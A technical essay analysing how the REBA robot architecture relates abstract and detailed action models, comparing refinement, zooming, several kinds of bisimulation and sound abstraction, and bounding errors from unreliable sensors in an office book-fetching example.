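Strong refinement (Definition 10) keeps the two conditions on states and changes the condition on paths. The new condition covers every abstract arrow from σ₁ to σ₂, every δ₁ extending σ₁, and every statement the robot can check in σ₂, such as "the book is in the kitchen" when the robot is in the kitchen. For each such combination, there must be a path of concrete actions from δ₁ to some δ₂ extending σ₂, again with every state on the path extending σ₁ or σ₂. In δ₂, the recorded observation must be true if the statement is true and false if it is false.

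When the robot moves to the kitchen and the book is in cell c6, the robot can go to c6 and test for the book there. If the book is in another room, the robot tours the kitchen and tests every cell. The definition applies to one statement at a time, so if there are two books, the path may be different for each.

Despite its name, strong refinement is weaker than weak refinement in one respect. Weak refinement (Definition 9) requires a path to every detailed end state, whereas strong refinement (Definition 10) requires a path only to some. An empty-handed move therefore satisfies Definition 10, because the end state can be one in which the book has stayed where it was. The printed proof of Proposition 4 includes the false claim that strong refinement implies weak refinement, and uses Proposition 3 to get the robot into the right room. The false claim doesn't invalidate the proof, which needs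 only one suitable end state, and this can be one in which the robot has not disturbed anything else. With the repairs to the bridge axiom and the observation rules, the argument works for the example office.

It would not work for a building where part of a room is accessible only through a corridor. Suppose the main library consists of a reading room and a book store, connected only by a corridor that the abstract model treats as a separate place. The robot is in the reading room and the textbook is in the store. In the abstract model both are in the main library, so the robot can grasp the book. In the detailed model the robot first has to enter the corridor, and a state with the robot in the corridor extends neither the start state nor the end state of the abstract arrow. Both definitions therefore fail, even if the choice of end state is relaxed.

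The failure shows a designer that "main library" is too coarse. Making the reading room and the store separate abstract places solves the problem, since the plan then includes the trip through the corridor. Sridharan and colleagues exclude such buildings from their example by assuming that the robot can get between places without using corridors. Their proof also assumes that paths inside two adjoining rooms connect all the cells of those rooms.

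### How far the two propositions reach

Propositions 3 and 4 apply only to the example office. The designer supplies the `component` facts, the bridge axioms and the conditions under which the robot can observe something, so a different building or a new kind of object needs its own proof. Sridharan and colleagues say that the same approach can establish weak refinement in many other robotics domains, but they do not state a general theorem. *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) reuses the construction for a robot whose abstract model includes a theory of intentions. To build the detailed model, the designers remove the rules about intentions, leave some others unchanged and write detailed versions of the rest, and each of these choices could break refinement.

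*REBA* gives an extended example of how easily this can happen. In this version of the office, cups have handles and bases, and the robot can grasp and observe only these parts. Sridharan and colleagues first use a two-way rule that a cup and its parts are always in the same cell, then replace it with a one-way bridge axiom that derives the cup's cell from the cell of any of its parts.

Suppose the robot grasps the cup's handle in the kitchen and moves to the office. The cup is in the robot's hand, so it must be in the office. But no printed rule moves the cup's base, so inertia leaves the base in the kitchen, and the bridge axiom places the cup there too. The cup can't be in both rooms, so the detailed model contains no such move, although the abstract model does. Keeping the two-way rule would avoid the contradiction. Neither proposition covers the cups, so proving them would not have exposed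 the error.

Refinement also guarantees little about what the robot will do. The detailed model might contain two routes to the kitchen, one safe and one past a staircase. The safe route is enough to satisfy the definition, even if the executor always takes the one past the staircase. For the same reason, Proposition 4 cannot reveal the fault in the observation rules. That fault adds a wrong outcome, in which the robot rules out a room too early, but keeps the correct one.

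*GARV* (2026) describes a check that addresses the problem of routes. Each action in a robot's plan has a contract that specifies which routes through a graph of the building the robot may choose, for instance all the shortest ones. A program then explores all of these routes while tracking the robot's progress through the plan. The resulting certificate is valid only if the robot keeps to its contracts. For the office robot, a designer would first have to work out which routes the executor's policy can produce, including those caused by slipping wheels.

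The path condition also applies in only one direction, from abstract actions to detailed paths. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) summarises a stricter framework based on bisimulation, which requires each model to match the other's steps.

### Zooming in on one action

Zooming is REBA's name for the step in which the controller cuts the detailed model down before each abstract action. The controller first decides which robots, objects and places are relevant. Something is relevant if it meets at least one of these conditions:

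- The action names it.
- It appears in a fact that the action makes true or false.
- It appears in the current value of a fluent on which the action's executability depends.

The controller then keeps the cells of the relevant rooms, along with the fluents, actions and rules that concern only relevant things. This step needs no further input from the designer.

When the robot moves empty-handed from the office to the kitchen, the robot and the kitchen are relevant because they are arguments of the action, and the office is relevant because the robot's location changes from there. No book is relevant. The zoomed model has eight physical states, one for each cell where the robot could be, compared with 272 in the full model. If the robot is carrying the textbook, the book is also relevant because its room changes too, and the number of states rises to 72. When the robot grasps the book in the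 main library, the robot and the book are relevant as arguments of the action, and the library is relevant because the two must be in the same place. The robot in *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* also takes its goal into account when it decides what is relevant.

*REBA* lists three requirements for zooming (Definition 12):

1. Every path in the zoomed model from a start state of the action to an end state corresponds to a path in the full detailed model.
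2. Every such path in the full model that uses only the zoomed model's actions corresponds to a path in the zoomed model.
3. Paths in the zoomed model have "sufficiently high probability for the probabilistic solver to find them".

Sridharan and colleagues prove none of the three, but they describe two related facts as "easy to show". The first is that limiting the abstract model to relevant things preserves the arrow for the current action. The second is that every zoomed start state has a path to a zoomed end state. This means that zooming leaves the robot at least one way to perform the action, but it does not show that the paths in the two models correspond.

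The zoomed model and the full model can fail to correspond because the test for relevance uses only the abstract rules. Suppose a designer adds a chair and a detailed rule that the robot cannot enter a cell containing a chair. The abstract model has no such rule, since a robot and a chair can share a room. In the abstract model, a move to the kitchen does not name the chair, change its location or depend on it, so zooming removes the chair. The zoomed model then contains paths that end in the chair's cell, and the full model has no matching paths.

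*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) says that a robot that builds a model for each task needs a way to assess whether the model is adequate for the decision at hand. It gives obstacles as an example of what the robot may need to take into account. REBA's control loop has no check of whether a model is adequate.

Zooming can also remove ways that an action might go wrong. It starts from a randomized version of the detailed model, in which an attempted move can leave the robot where it was or take it to any neighbouring cell. A robot heading for the kitchen could therefore slip through another open door into the main library. The zoomed model has no library cells, so the executor's belief state cannot represent this outcome. The second requirement allows this omission because it concerns only paths that reach the end of the action.

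The third requirement is not yet a formal condition because it sets no threshold and does not specify a solver or a time limit. The probability of a single path is also a poor measure of success. If each move works with probability 0.85, the path on which five moves all succeed has a probability of only about 0.44, yet a robot that retries after each failure will almost certainly arrive. A usable condition would set a minimum probability of completing the action under the policy the solver returns.

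The zoomed model is least adequate when a default is wrong. For the first grasp in the textbook task, the planner assumes that the book is in the main library, and all 20 states of the zoomed model place it there. Suppose the executor starts with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four cells, tests each cell once with a sensor that is right 95% of the time, and gets four negative results. The results count equally against each cell, and the model has no state in which the book is somewhere else, so Bayes' rule returns every probability to 1/4. The controller can conclude that the book is not in the library only by using the observation rules, which derive this from the four negative tests.

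## Do stricter ways of matching abstract and detailed models work for robots?

Relations stricter than refinement catch errors that refinement misses, but the exact versions rarely hold for a robot with unreliable wheels and cameras. REBA's refinement requires only that each abstract action can be carried out by some path of small actions. A bisimulation also requires the abstract model to match everything the detailed model can do. Researchers have developed this idea for robots mainly in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing change.

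In the situation calculus, a situation is a history of actions. The constant S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A fluent has a situation as its last argument, so `loc(book, kitchen, s)` means that the book is in the kitchen in situation s. A basic action theory describes a domain mainly through three groups of axioms, which state what holds in S₀, when each action is possible, and how each fluent's value after an action depends on the action and the situation before it. Axioms in the last group, called successor state axioms, serve the same purpose as causal laws and inertia in ALd. The description of S₀ may be incomplete. For example, it may not specify which cell the book is in.

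### Mapping abstract actions to programs

Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, connect an abstract theory to a detailed one through a refinement mapping, m, which the designer supplies. It translates each abstract fluent into a formula about the detailed world, and each abstract action into a program of detailed actions. The programs are in ConGolog, a language with tests, sequences, loops and free choices. For the office robot, "the book is in the kitchen" becomes "the book is in some cell of the kitchen". A first attempt at a program for grasping the book might be:

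`(π c. move*(rob1, c))* ; grasp*(rob1, book)`

The robot chooses a cell c and moves there, repeats this any number of times, and then grasps the book. The symbol π marks the choice, and the star after the bracket marks the repetition. The stars on `move*` and `grasp*` mark detailed actions, as in REBA.

An m-bisimulation is a set of pairs, each made up of an abstract situation and a detailed one. It includes the pair of initial situations, and every pair in it meets three conditions:

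1. Each abstract fluent has the same value as its translation.
2. If an abstract action is possible, its program can run to completion in at least one way that leads to another pair in the set.
3. If the program can run to completion, the abstract action is possible, and every way of completing the program leads to another pair in the set.

The second condition resembles refinement. The third is new, and the program for grasping violates it. Suppose the robot is in the office and the book is in the kitchen. The program can run to completion, because the robot can go to the kitchen and grasp the book there, but the abstract model allows grasping only when the robot and the book are in the same room. The designer can fix the program by adding an initial test that both are in the same room. Checking refinement would not have revealed the problem, because refinement covers only the actions that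 the abstract model allows.

The third condition also applies to every result of a program. Suppose the designer translates "move to the kitchen" into a program that takes the robot through any doorway out of the office. One run ends in the kitchen, which is enough for refinement. Another ends in the main library, which matches no result of the abstract action.

In other respects m-bisimulation is more lenient than refinement. It compares the two models only before and after each program, whereas REBA restricts every state on the path. A library whose book store can be reached only through a corridor fails both of REBA's definitions, but it can pass m-bisimulation because the program for grasping may cross the corridor. The program also needs only one matching end state, so an empty-handed robot doesn't have to move a book from one cell to another, which REBA's Definition 9 would require.

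### Sound and complete abstraction

An m-bisimulation relates two fully specified worlds, but a theory with an incomplete initial description allows many. Logicians call each of them a model of the theory. To avoid confusion with the robot's two models, they are called scenarios here. Banihashemi and colleagues define two relations between theories:

- The abstract theory is a sound abstraction if every detailed scenario has an m-bisimilar abstract scenario.
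- It is a complete abstraction if every abstract scenario has an m-bisimilar detailed scenario.

If the abstraction is sound and the abstract theory implies that a plan is possible and reaches the goal, then in every detailed scenario some run of the plan's programs reaches the goal. All completed runs of the same plan have the same abstract result. The robot can therefore work out the details of one action at a time, without ever having to revise an earlier choice to make a later action possible.

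Conversely, an abstraction is complete if the abstract theory implies that a plan works whenever the detailed theory implies that some run of the plan's programs reaches the goal. The planner can then find every abstract plan that the detailed theory guarantees.

A planner that treats a default as a fact can have a complete abstraction that is not sound. Suppose the textbook starts in the main library in the planner's theory, while the detailed theory allows it to be in any cell of the building. The abstraction is complete because the abstract scenario has a detailed counterpart, in which the book is in a library cell, but it is not sound because a detailed scenario with the book in the kitchen has no abstract counterpart. Banihashemi and colleagues point out that someone who uses an unsound abstraction must check its results at the detailed level. The office robot does this when it goes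 to the library and looks for the book.

In their own example, which has the opposite gap, the abstraction is sound but not complete. An agent must deliver a shipment, and priority shipments cannot take route B. The detailed theory records the shipment as express, which gives it priority, but the abstract theory does not specify whether it has priority. The plan that uses routes A and C works at both levels. However, the abstract theory also allows a scenario in which the shipment lacks priority and can take route B, and no detailed scenario matches it. Adding the missing fact and a complete list of routes makes the abstraction complete as well.

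To prove soundness, a designer does not have to construct a bisimulation for every scenario. Banihashemi and colleagues show that an abstraction is sound exactly when the detailed theory implies three things:

- (a) The translation of every abstract fact about S₀ is true.
- (b) The translated precondition of each abstract action holds exactly when the action's program can run to completion.
- (c) When a program finishes, the translated fluents have the values that the abstract successor state axioms predict.

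Conditions (b) and (c) must hold in every situation that the robot can reach by completing a series of these programs. Of the faults described above, treating the default as a fact violates (a), the untested program for grasping violates (b), and the program that uses any doorway violates (c). A theorem prover can try to prove all three conditions, and for an office with 272 detailed states a program could also check them exhaustively. A sound abstraction is also complete exactly when every initial state that the abstract theory allows has a matching detailed one.

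Soundness does not guarantee that the robot can find the successful run, because the run may differ between scenarios and a robot that doesn't know which cell the book is in cannot tell which scenario it faces. REBA's strong refinement partly addresses this problem by requiring paths on which the robot checks the result of an action. The basic form of sound abstraction does not require such paths.

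A designer can also compute the abstract theory instead of writing it and then checking it. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to derive the abstract initial facts, preconditions and successor state axioms from a detailed theory and a mapping by rewriting formulas. The result is sound and complete by construction, but the method restricts the mapping and allows only a limited class of programs. The abstract theory uses linear integer arithmetic, so its fluents can be numbers, such as how many blocks are stacked above a given block. SMT solvers, which are automatic provers for logic combined with arithmetic, can decide such formulas, so a designer could use one to check what a single abstract action does.

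### Actions with more than one outcome

So far each detailed action has had exactly one outcome. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) divides an action into the agent's choice and the environment's reaction. In the paper's example, the agent chooses to drive along a road and the environment determines whether a tyre goes flat. A strong plan reaches the goal whatever the environment does. If the agent has a strong abstract plan and can always complete each abstract action at the detailed level, then some refinement of that plan is a strong detailed plan.

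The office robot does not meet the requirement that it can always complete each action. Any attempt to enter the next cell can fail, and if every attempt failed, the robot would stay where it is forever. A robot that keeps trying will almost certainly arrive, but it has no strong plan, meaning one that succeeds however the environment reacts. The result also assumes that the agent sees how the environment reacted, which a robot with an unreliable camera often cannot.

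### Hiding noise behind a noiseless action

Sridharan and colleagues object in *REBA* that a bisimulation between the two theories "often does not hold for robotics domains". They give no example, but one can be constructed with their robot. Suppose the executor stops once it assigns probability 0.9 to the robot having reached the kitchen. Sometimes the program will finish with the robot still in the office. Moving to the kitchen always succeeds in the abstract model, so this run has no match there and the third condition fails. Refinement avoids this problem because REBA defines it on the detailed model before adding errors in movement and sensing.

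*Abstracting Noisy Robot Programs* (Hofmann and Belle, 2023) offers a way to avoid the objection by including the robot's beliefs in the comparison. In its logic, B(φ : r) means that the robot believes φ with probability r, and Kφ ("the robot knows φ") means that it believes φ with probability 1. The theory gives the likelihood of each action's possible outcomes and lists the outcomes that the robot cannot tell apart. For instance, a robot that tries to move one unit cannot tell directly whether it has moved or stayed still.

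Their bisimulation keeps the three conditions above and adds two about belief. Matching states must give the robot the same degrees of belief, and every state that the robot cannot distinguish from its current one must also have a match in the other model. One abstract state usually corresponds to many detailed states, whose combined probability must equal that of the abstract state. In an example from Hofmann's *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2023), an abstract state has a weight of 1 out of a total of 4, and the matching detailed states have a combined weight of 0.7 out of 2.8, so both probabilities are one quarter.

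Their main example is a robot that starts three units from a wall. Distances of up to 2 count as near, those above 2 and up to 5 as mid, and anything greater as far. The robot moves the intended distance with probability 0.6, and one unit less or one unit more with probability 0.2 each. Its sonar reading is correct with probability 0.8, and one unit too low or too high with probability 0.1 each. The abstract theory omits these details and has two actions, `goto(near)` and `goto(far)`, which always succeed.

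The mapping translates `goto(near)` into a loop. The robot takes a sonar reading, and then alternates between moving one unit towards the wall and taking another reading until it knows that its distance is at most 2. Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs for the first move:

| Distance | After the move | If the sonar then reads 2 | If the sonar then reads 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
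| 2 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |

After a reading of 2, the robot believes with probability 0.96 that it is near the wall, which is not enough to stop, so it continues. A reading of 1 rules out a distance of 3, because the sonar is never wrong by two units. The robot then knows it is near and stops. Every completed run therefore ends near the wall with a belief of exactly 1, as in the abstract theory.

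Hofmann and Belle prove that if an abstract theory is sound and complete in this sense, a formula follows from it exactly when the formula's translation follows from the detailed theory. The theorem covers formulas about the present state and about the result of a given program, including formulas about belief. They also prove that the abstract theory of the wall robot is sound and complete, so a designer can verify the plan `goto(near); goto(far)` without using probabilities. This plan has two actions, whereas a single run printed for the same task in *Using Abstraction for Interpretable Robot Programs in Stochastic Domains* (Hofmann and Belle, 2022) contains 17 detailed actions.

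The printed examples contain several slips. In the 2022 paper, the abstract robot starts near the wall, but the detailed robot starts at distance 3, which does not count as near. This violates the first condition of a bisimulation, and the 2023 paper corrects it by adding a location called "mid". The 17-action run ends at distance 5, although the robot should continue until it knows the distance is greater than 5. The 2023 conference paper also has a rule that moves the robot to whatever distance the sonar measures, which Hofmann removes in the thesis.

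The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The robot's beliefs about how actions and sensors work, including the error probabilities, are correct.
- The robot finishes one abstract action before starting the next. If it could mix the steps of two programs, some runs would match neither order of the abstract actions.
- No detailed state matches two different abstract states.
- Programs terminate. The theorem covers only completed runs, so it does not limit how often a program fails to finish. If the robot's wheels sometimes jammed for good during `goto(far)`, those runs would not count, and the abstract action could still "always succeed".

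The wall example also depends on the sonar's errors having a strict limit. The errors of the office robot's camera and wheels have no such limit. In the two-cell room, one sensor reading raised the belief in cell 1 to about 0.99, and further readings could bring it closer to 1 but never reach it. A loop that runs until the robot is certain would never finish. If the designer let the loop stop at 0.99, the detailed belief would no longer equal the abstract belief of 1, and the bisimulation would fail. Hofmann and Belle's method therefore answers the objection for robots that can become certain, but not for REBA's robot, which acts on thresholds.

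Programs whose tests refer to the robot's own beliefs, like the loop for `goto(near)`, are called belief programs. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) studies which of their properties a computer can decide.

### Allowing a small difference in probability

Probabilistic bisimulation compares probabilities directly and does not require certainty. Once a designer fixes the executor's policy, the robot and its surroundings form a Markov chain. The designer can then divide the states of the chain into groups. The division is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy the same basic facts and, for every group G:

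Σ_{u∈G} P(s, u) = Σ_{u∈G} P(t, u)

States s and t have the same total probability of moving to each group in the next step. The designer can then replace each group with a single state without changing the truth value of any PCTL formula.

For the office robot, a natural choice is to group the detailed states by room and treat each abstract action as a single step. Suppose the executor completes "move to the kitchen" with probability 0.990 from office cell c1 and 0.995 from c2, which is closer to the door. Because these probabilities differ, the cells cannot be in the same group, and the abstract state "in the office" has no exact justification. Even if the true probabilities were equal, estimates from trials would almost always differ.

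An ε-bisimulation allows matching states to differ by up to ε in these probabilities. The resulting error grows with the number of steps. At each step, one can pair the random outcomes of the two models so that they match with probability at least 1 − ε. The models then match for k steps in a row with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. For any property that depends only on the first k steps, the two probabilities therefore differ by at most:

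1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In the textbook task, the plan has four abstract actions. Suppose the abstract model assigns each a success probability of 0.990, while the true value lies between 0.990 and 0.995 depending on the cell. With ε = 0.005 and k = 4, the bound is about 0.020. The abstract model predicts that the plan succeeds with probability 0.961. If every action actually succeeds with probability 0.995, the plan succeeds with probability 0.980, so the error is just within the bound. But if the designer compared the models after every small movement, the bound for a 100-step run would be 0.39, which is too large to be useful.

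*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) attributes the finite-horizon result to Bian and Abate and confirms that their bound is tight. It also shows that the probability of ever reaching a state can differ greatly between ε-bisimilar states. Suppose a parked robot stays where it is forever in one model, but rolls onto a staircase with probability 0.001 per step in another. The models differ by only 0.001, but the probability of eventually reaching the stairs is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A designer therefore can't use a small ε alone to justify a safety claim with no time limit.

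Some specifications set a deadline in seconds instead of a number of steps. For these, *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) uses two tolerances, one for the probability of each transition and one for how quickly the system leaves a state. It proves bounds on the resulting error in the probability of reaching a goal within a given time.

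### Using a single language

A designer can avoid matching two models by describing everything in one language, such as P-log. Another option, pBC+, adds probabilities to an action language, so one action can have several outcomes with different probabilities. With a single language, the statements that tie cells to rooms are ordinary rules of the same theory, and the commitment step is unnecessary. After an unsuccessful search, the robot could keep a small probability that the textbook is in the main library and go back there if it found nothing elsewhere.

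The disadvantage is the amount of computation. The simplest exact method lists every possible history. If each step includes a movement with two outcomes and a sensor reading with two outcomes, ten steps produce 4¹⁰ (more than a million) histories from each starting state. The executor's Bayesian update needs only one number per state, however long the history. Better algorithms for unified languages avoid listing all histories, but in 2019 they were often approximate, according to *REBA*. If the designer adds a simpler model of rooms to speed up planning, someone must again prove that it matches the full model.

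Some robots combine logic with probabilistic models by using a probabilistic extension of answer set programming to set parameters of a POMDP. This gives the POMDP better starting information, but according to *REBA*, these systems do not formally define the link between the two representations.

The relations between separate models compare as follows:

| Relation | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
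|---|---|---|
| Refinement (*REBA*) | Every abstract action has a path of small actions | Whether other paths have the same result |
| m-bisimulation | Every completed program has the result of its abstract action | What happens while a program is running |
| Sound abstraction | A plan proved at the abstract level has a successful run in every detailed scenario | Whether the robot can tell which run to choose |
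| Complete abstraction | The planner can find every plan that the detailed theory guarantees | Whether the plans it finds work |
| Bisimulation with beliefs (Hofmann and Belle) | Facts and degrees of belief match after every completed program | Whether programs finish |
| Exact probabilistic bisimulation | Every PCTL formula has the same truth value in both models | Any case in which the probabilities differ at all |
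| ε-bisimulation | Probabilities over k steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ | Properties with no time limit |

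## What guarantee is left once sensors and actuators are unreliable?

When sensing and movement are unreliable, the only guarantee left for REBA's robot is that it will reach its goal, or correctly report failure, "with high probability". *REBA* supports this claim only with an informal argument. Its last two propositions cover only the construction of the POMDP that the executor uses for each abstract action. The article also gives a formula for the chance that the robot commits to something false, but the formula breaks down when the robot concludes that a book is not in a room and so moves on to the next library.

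### From detailed rules to a POMDP

The detailed model is deterministic at first, so a robot that moves to a neighbouring cell always arrives. The designer then randomises it by replacing the law for each unreliable action with one that allows several outcomes. The new law for moving is:

`move*(R, C2) causes loc*(R) = {C : range(loc*(R), C)}`

The set on the right contains the robot's current cell and every neighbouring cell, and the robot may end up in any of them. Similarly, a grasp may leave the hand full or empty, and a test for a book may come out true or false. Trials with the robot give a probability for each outcome. In one example, the robot reaches the intended cell with probability 0.85, and the other cells in range share the remaining 0.15 equally.

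After zooming in on one abstract action, the controller builds the POMDP automatically. An appendix of *REBA* shows the result for grasping a textbook in a room with two cells:

- There are six physical states. In two of them the robot holds the book, in one cell or the other. In the other four its hand is empty, and the robot and the book can each be in either cell. A seventh, absorbing state means that the action is over.
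- The robot has nine actions. It can move to either cell, grasp, finish, or carry out one of five tests: whether it is in cell 0, whether it is in cell 1, the same two questions about the book, and whether the book is in its hand.
- Each test gives a positive or negative observation. All other actions give the observation "none".
- For every state, an answer set solver lists the outcomes that the rules allow, and the controller enters their probabilities in the tables for T and O.
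- The rewards are as before: 100 or −100 for finishing, and −1 for any other action.

The uniform starting belief discards information. The robot holds the book in two of the six physical states, so it begins with a belief of 1/3 that it is holding the book, even though its hand is empty in the planner's current state. The uniform belief also discards information about which cell the robot reached at the end of the previous action.

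### What Propositions 5 and 6 cover

According to Proposition 5, a physical action can take the POMDP from state s to state s′ exactly when the zoomed rules have an answer set in which it does so. Proposition 6 is the corresponding result for tests and observations, although its second half refers to the program for physical actions, evidently by misprint. Sridharan and colleagues call both propositions "true by construction" because the controller fills in the POMDP's tables from those answer sets.

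The propositions therefore determine which entries in the tables can be greater than zero. This is useful because an outcome missing from T can never enter the robot's belief state, whatever its sensors report. But the propositions don't cover the size of the entries, so a POMDP in which a grasp succeeds one time in a million would satisfy both. They also don't cover the starting belief, the rewards, the policy, or anything that zooming has already removed.

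The printed tables for the two-cell room don't quite fit the construction. The detailed rules let a robot test only the cell it is in, but the tables let it test either cell from anywhere, with 95% accuracy. The tables also include false alarms, in which the robot "finds" a book in an empty cell 5% of the time, but the printed randomised law for tests covers only the case where the object is in the cell. A designer would have to change the rules or the tables before Proposition 6 applied to this example.

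A robot that is unsure of its state may try an action that the rules forbid there, so the POMDP must specify what happens when it does. The construction assumes that a forbidden physical action has no effect. Grasping when the book is already in the hand is therefore harmless in the model, although a real gripper might drop the book. For forbidden tests, the printed algorithm leaves a row of zeros, which is not a probability distribution.

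### The argument for the control loop

Algorithm 3, REBA's control loop, connects the planner and the executor. *REBA* states that "It is not difficult to show that the algorithm satisfies the specifications", then restates the claim for achievable and unachievable goals. The appendices prove Propositions 1 to 4, but *REBA* doesn't number this claim or give a proof of it.

Sridharan and colleagues come closest to listing their premises in an earlier paragraph on computational error. They write that an optimal policy is the one most likely to achieve an abstract action if the abstract model is correct, the statistics from the training phase describe the domain accurately, and the reward function rewards the desired behaviour. Since their solver is approximate, they also need its policy to be close to optimal.

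The condition on rewards is stricter than it looks, because an optimal policy maximises expected reward, not the chance of success. The choice of rewards therefore also determines how sure the robot is when it stops. Suppose the robot and the book are in the same cell, and the robot has just tried to grasp the book, which works with probability 0.95. Finishing now has an expected reward of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. A second grasp has a reward of −1 but raises the robot's belief that it holds the book to 0.9975, so the expected total is 98.5. A third grasp would lower the total to about 98, so the robot does best to grasp twice and finish. If the designer had chosen rewards of 10 and −10 for finishing, the expected total would be 9 after one grasp and 8.95 after two. The robot would then stop at a belief of 0.95, although a more reliable policy was available.

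The printed listing implements this choice incorrectly. Its `finish` action sends the robot to a state picked at random, but the algorithm requires the absorbing state. A solver given this listing would count expected rewards after finishing, which would favor finishing sooner.

Even if all the premises hold, "most likely" only compares a policy with other policies. If a grasp works 60% of the time and a failed grasp always knocks the book behind the shelf, the best policy succeeds 60% of the time. The solver's guarantee limits regret, the expected reward lost by using the approximate policy instead of the best one. With rewards of 100 for success and −100 for failure, one percentage point of success is worth 2 units of reward. A policy within 2 units of the best may therefore succeed one percentage point less often, or even less if it makes up some reward by taking fewer steps.

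The argument also depends on premises the paragraph omits. The true state must be one of the states in the zoomed POMDP. Sensor errors must be independent across readings, given the state. People must not move the book during the search, because the planner's rules have no action for a person moving a book.

### Whether the loop has to end

Whenever an action doesn't produce the expected abstract state, Algorithm 3 calls the planner for a new plan and reports failure only if there is none. It sets no limit on the number of new plans.

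Suppose the gripper has jammed. The robot finds the book in the main library, fails to grasp it, and correctly records that the book is there and that its hand is empty. Nothing in this history rules out grasping, so the planner returns the same plan every time. The goal is unachievable, but the robot never reports failure, which contradicts the second half of the claim. If the gripper were only unreliable, and each attempt worked with probability at least p > 0 whatever had happened before, n attempts would all fail with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, so the loop would end with probability 1.

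A retry limit would guarantee that execution ends, but a failure report could then mean that the robot gave up on an achievable goal. With three attempts that each work 90% of the time, this would happen once in a thousand tasks.

The loop can also end too soon. Suppose the camera mistakes another book for the textbook, and the controller commits at step 1 to the textbook being in the main library. After a closer search, it commits to the opposite at step 2. No recorded action moved the book, and the planner can withdraw only defaults about step 0, so the program has no answer set. The robot reports failure before searching the other three places. The same happens if both observations were correct and a colleague took the book away in between.

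*REBA* criticises robots that reason in classical logic because "incorrect commitments can lead to irrecoverable failures", but a wrong observation has the same effect on *REBA*'s own planner. A designer could add consistency-restoring rules that reject observations, but would also need a rule for which exception to prefer. Without one, the solver minimises the number of exceptions, so after one failed search it could reject the search result as easily as the default and send the robot back to the same library.

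### How errors accumulate over several commitments

The one explicit error formula in *REBA* concerns commitments. If the executor assigns probability p to a statement and the controller commits to it, the commitment is wrong with probability 1 − p. For a series of commitments with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability that at least one is wrong is:

1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The formula follows from the chain rule of probability. The first commitment is correct with probability p₁, the second is correct with probability p₂ given that the first is, and so on. The product of these probabilities is the probability that all the commitments are correct.

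The textbook plan has four abstract actions, so it needs at least four commitments. If each has a probability of 0.9 of being correct, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. At 0.99 each, it is about 4%. Keeping the chance of an error under 5% requires a probability of about 0.987 for each commitment, well above the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 that *REBA* mentions. The detour to the auxiliary library adds two more commitments, which raises the chance of an error to 47% at 0.9 and 6% at 0.99. These figures are for a robot that commits exactly at its threshold, but in practice the belief often jumps past it, as in the two-cell room, where one sensor reading raised it from 0.85 to 0.99.

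Hofmann and Belle avoid this accumulation by requiring a belief of exactly 1, which REBA's robot can never reach.

The later probabilities in the product must be conditional on the earlier commitments being correct. If the robot has picked up the wrong textbook because the two covers look alike, its statements that it has found the book, that it is holding it and that the book is in the office are all false. Multiplying their separate probabilities as if the errors were independent would overstate the chance that at least one is wrong.

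The union bound still applies when the designer knows only the separate probabilities. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error chances, however the errors depend on each other. For four commitments that are each correct with probability 0.9, that chance is at most 40%. It is also at least 10%, because each commitment alone has a 10% chance of being wrong.

REBA's executor doesn't strictly supply conditional probabilities either. It builds a new POMDP for each abstract action and normally restarts from a uniform belief, so the probabilities come from separate models with different starting assumptions. To justify multiplying them, we would have to show that each is a lower bound on the true conditional probability.

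The formula also requires calibrated beliefs, which means that statements the robot assigns 0.99 must be true 99% of the time. If they are true only 95% of the time, about 19% of tasks with four commitments will include an error, instead of 4%. Repeated readings can easily cause such overconfidence. Starting from even odds, three positive readings from a sensor that is right 95% of the time raise the belief to 0.9999. If a shadow causes the same mistake in every image, the three readings provide no more evidence than one, and the belief should be 0.95.

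A wrong commitment does not always ruin the task. If the controller commits to the hand being empty when the robot is holding the book, the only result may be an unnecessary second grasp. An error about which cell the robot is in may not even affect the planner. If the robot believes it is in kitchen cell c5 but is in kitchen cell c6, the statement "the robot is in the kitchen" is still true.

The difference between cells and rooms also affects when an action should count as finished. The executor waits for a single state to become probable. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the belief is 0.60 in c5 and 0.39 in c6, both of which are in the kitchen. Neither state reaches the threshold, even though the robot is in the kitchen with probability 0.99. The controller should instead sum the probabilities of all states in which the abstract statement is true.

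Correct commitments don't guarantee success, since a robot can correctly report that each grasp failed and never manage to pick up the object. A bound on the probability of task failure therefore has to add the chance that an action fails to the chance of a false commitment.

### Concluding that a book is absent

In the textbook task, the robot changes its plan because it commits to the statement that the book is not in the main library. The error formula requires a probability for this statement, but the POMDP doesn't have one because all six physical states in the appendix example place the book in the room. Applied literally, the formula would give this commitment an error probability of 1.

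The commitment is based instead on the logical rules about observations, which treat every negative test as correct. In an imaginary dialogue between the planner and the executor, *REBA* acknowledges "a small probability that I missed the book", but no part of the architecture calculates it.

To calculate it, a designer could add a state in which the book is elsewhere. Take a library with four cells and a test that is right 95% of the time, whether or not the book is in the cell. If the book is in one of the cells, a sweep of four negative tests requires one miss and three correct results, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95³. If the book is elsewhere, all four results are correct, with probability 0.95⁴. Each negative sweep therefore divides the odds that the book is in the library by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The resulting probability of absence depends heavily on how strongly the robot expected to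 find the book there:

| Probability of the book being in the library before the search | Probability of absence after one negative sweep | After two negative sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.976 |
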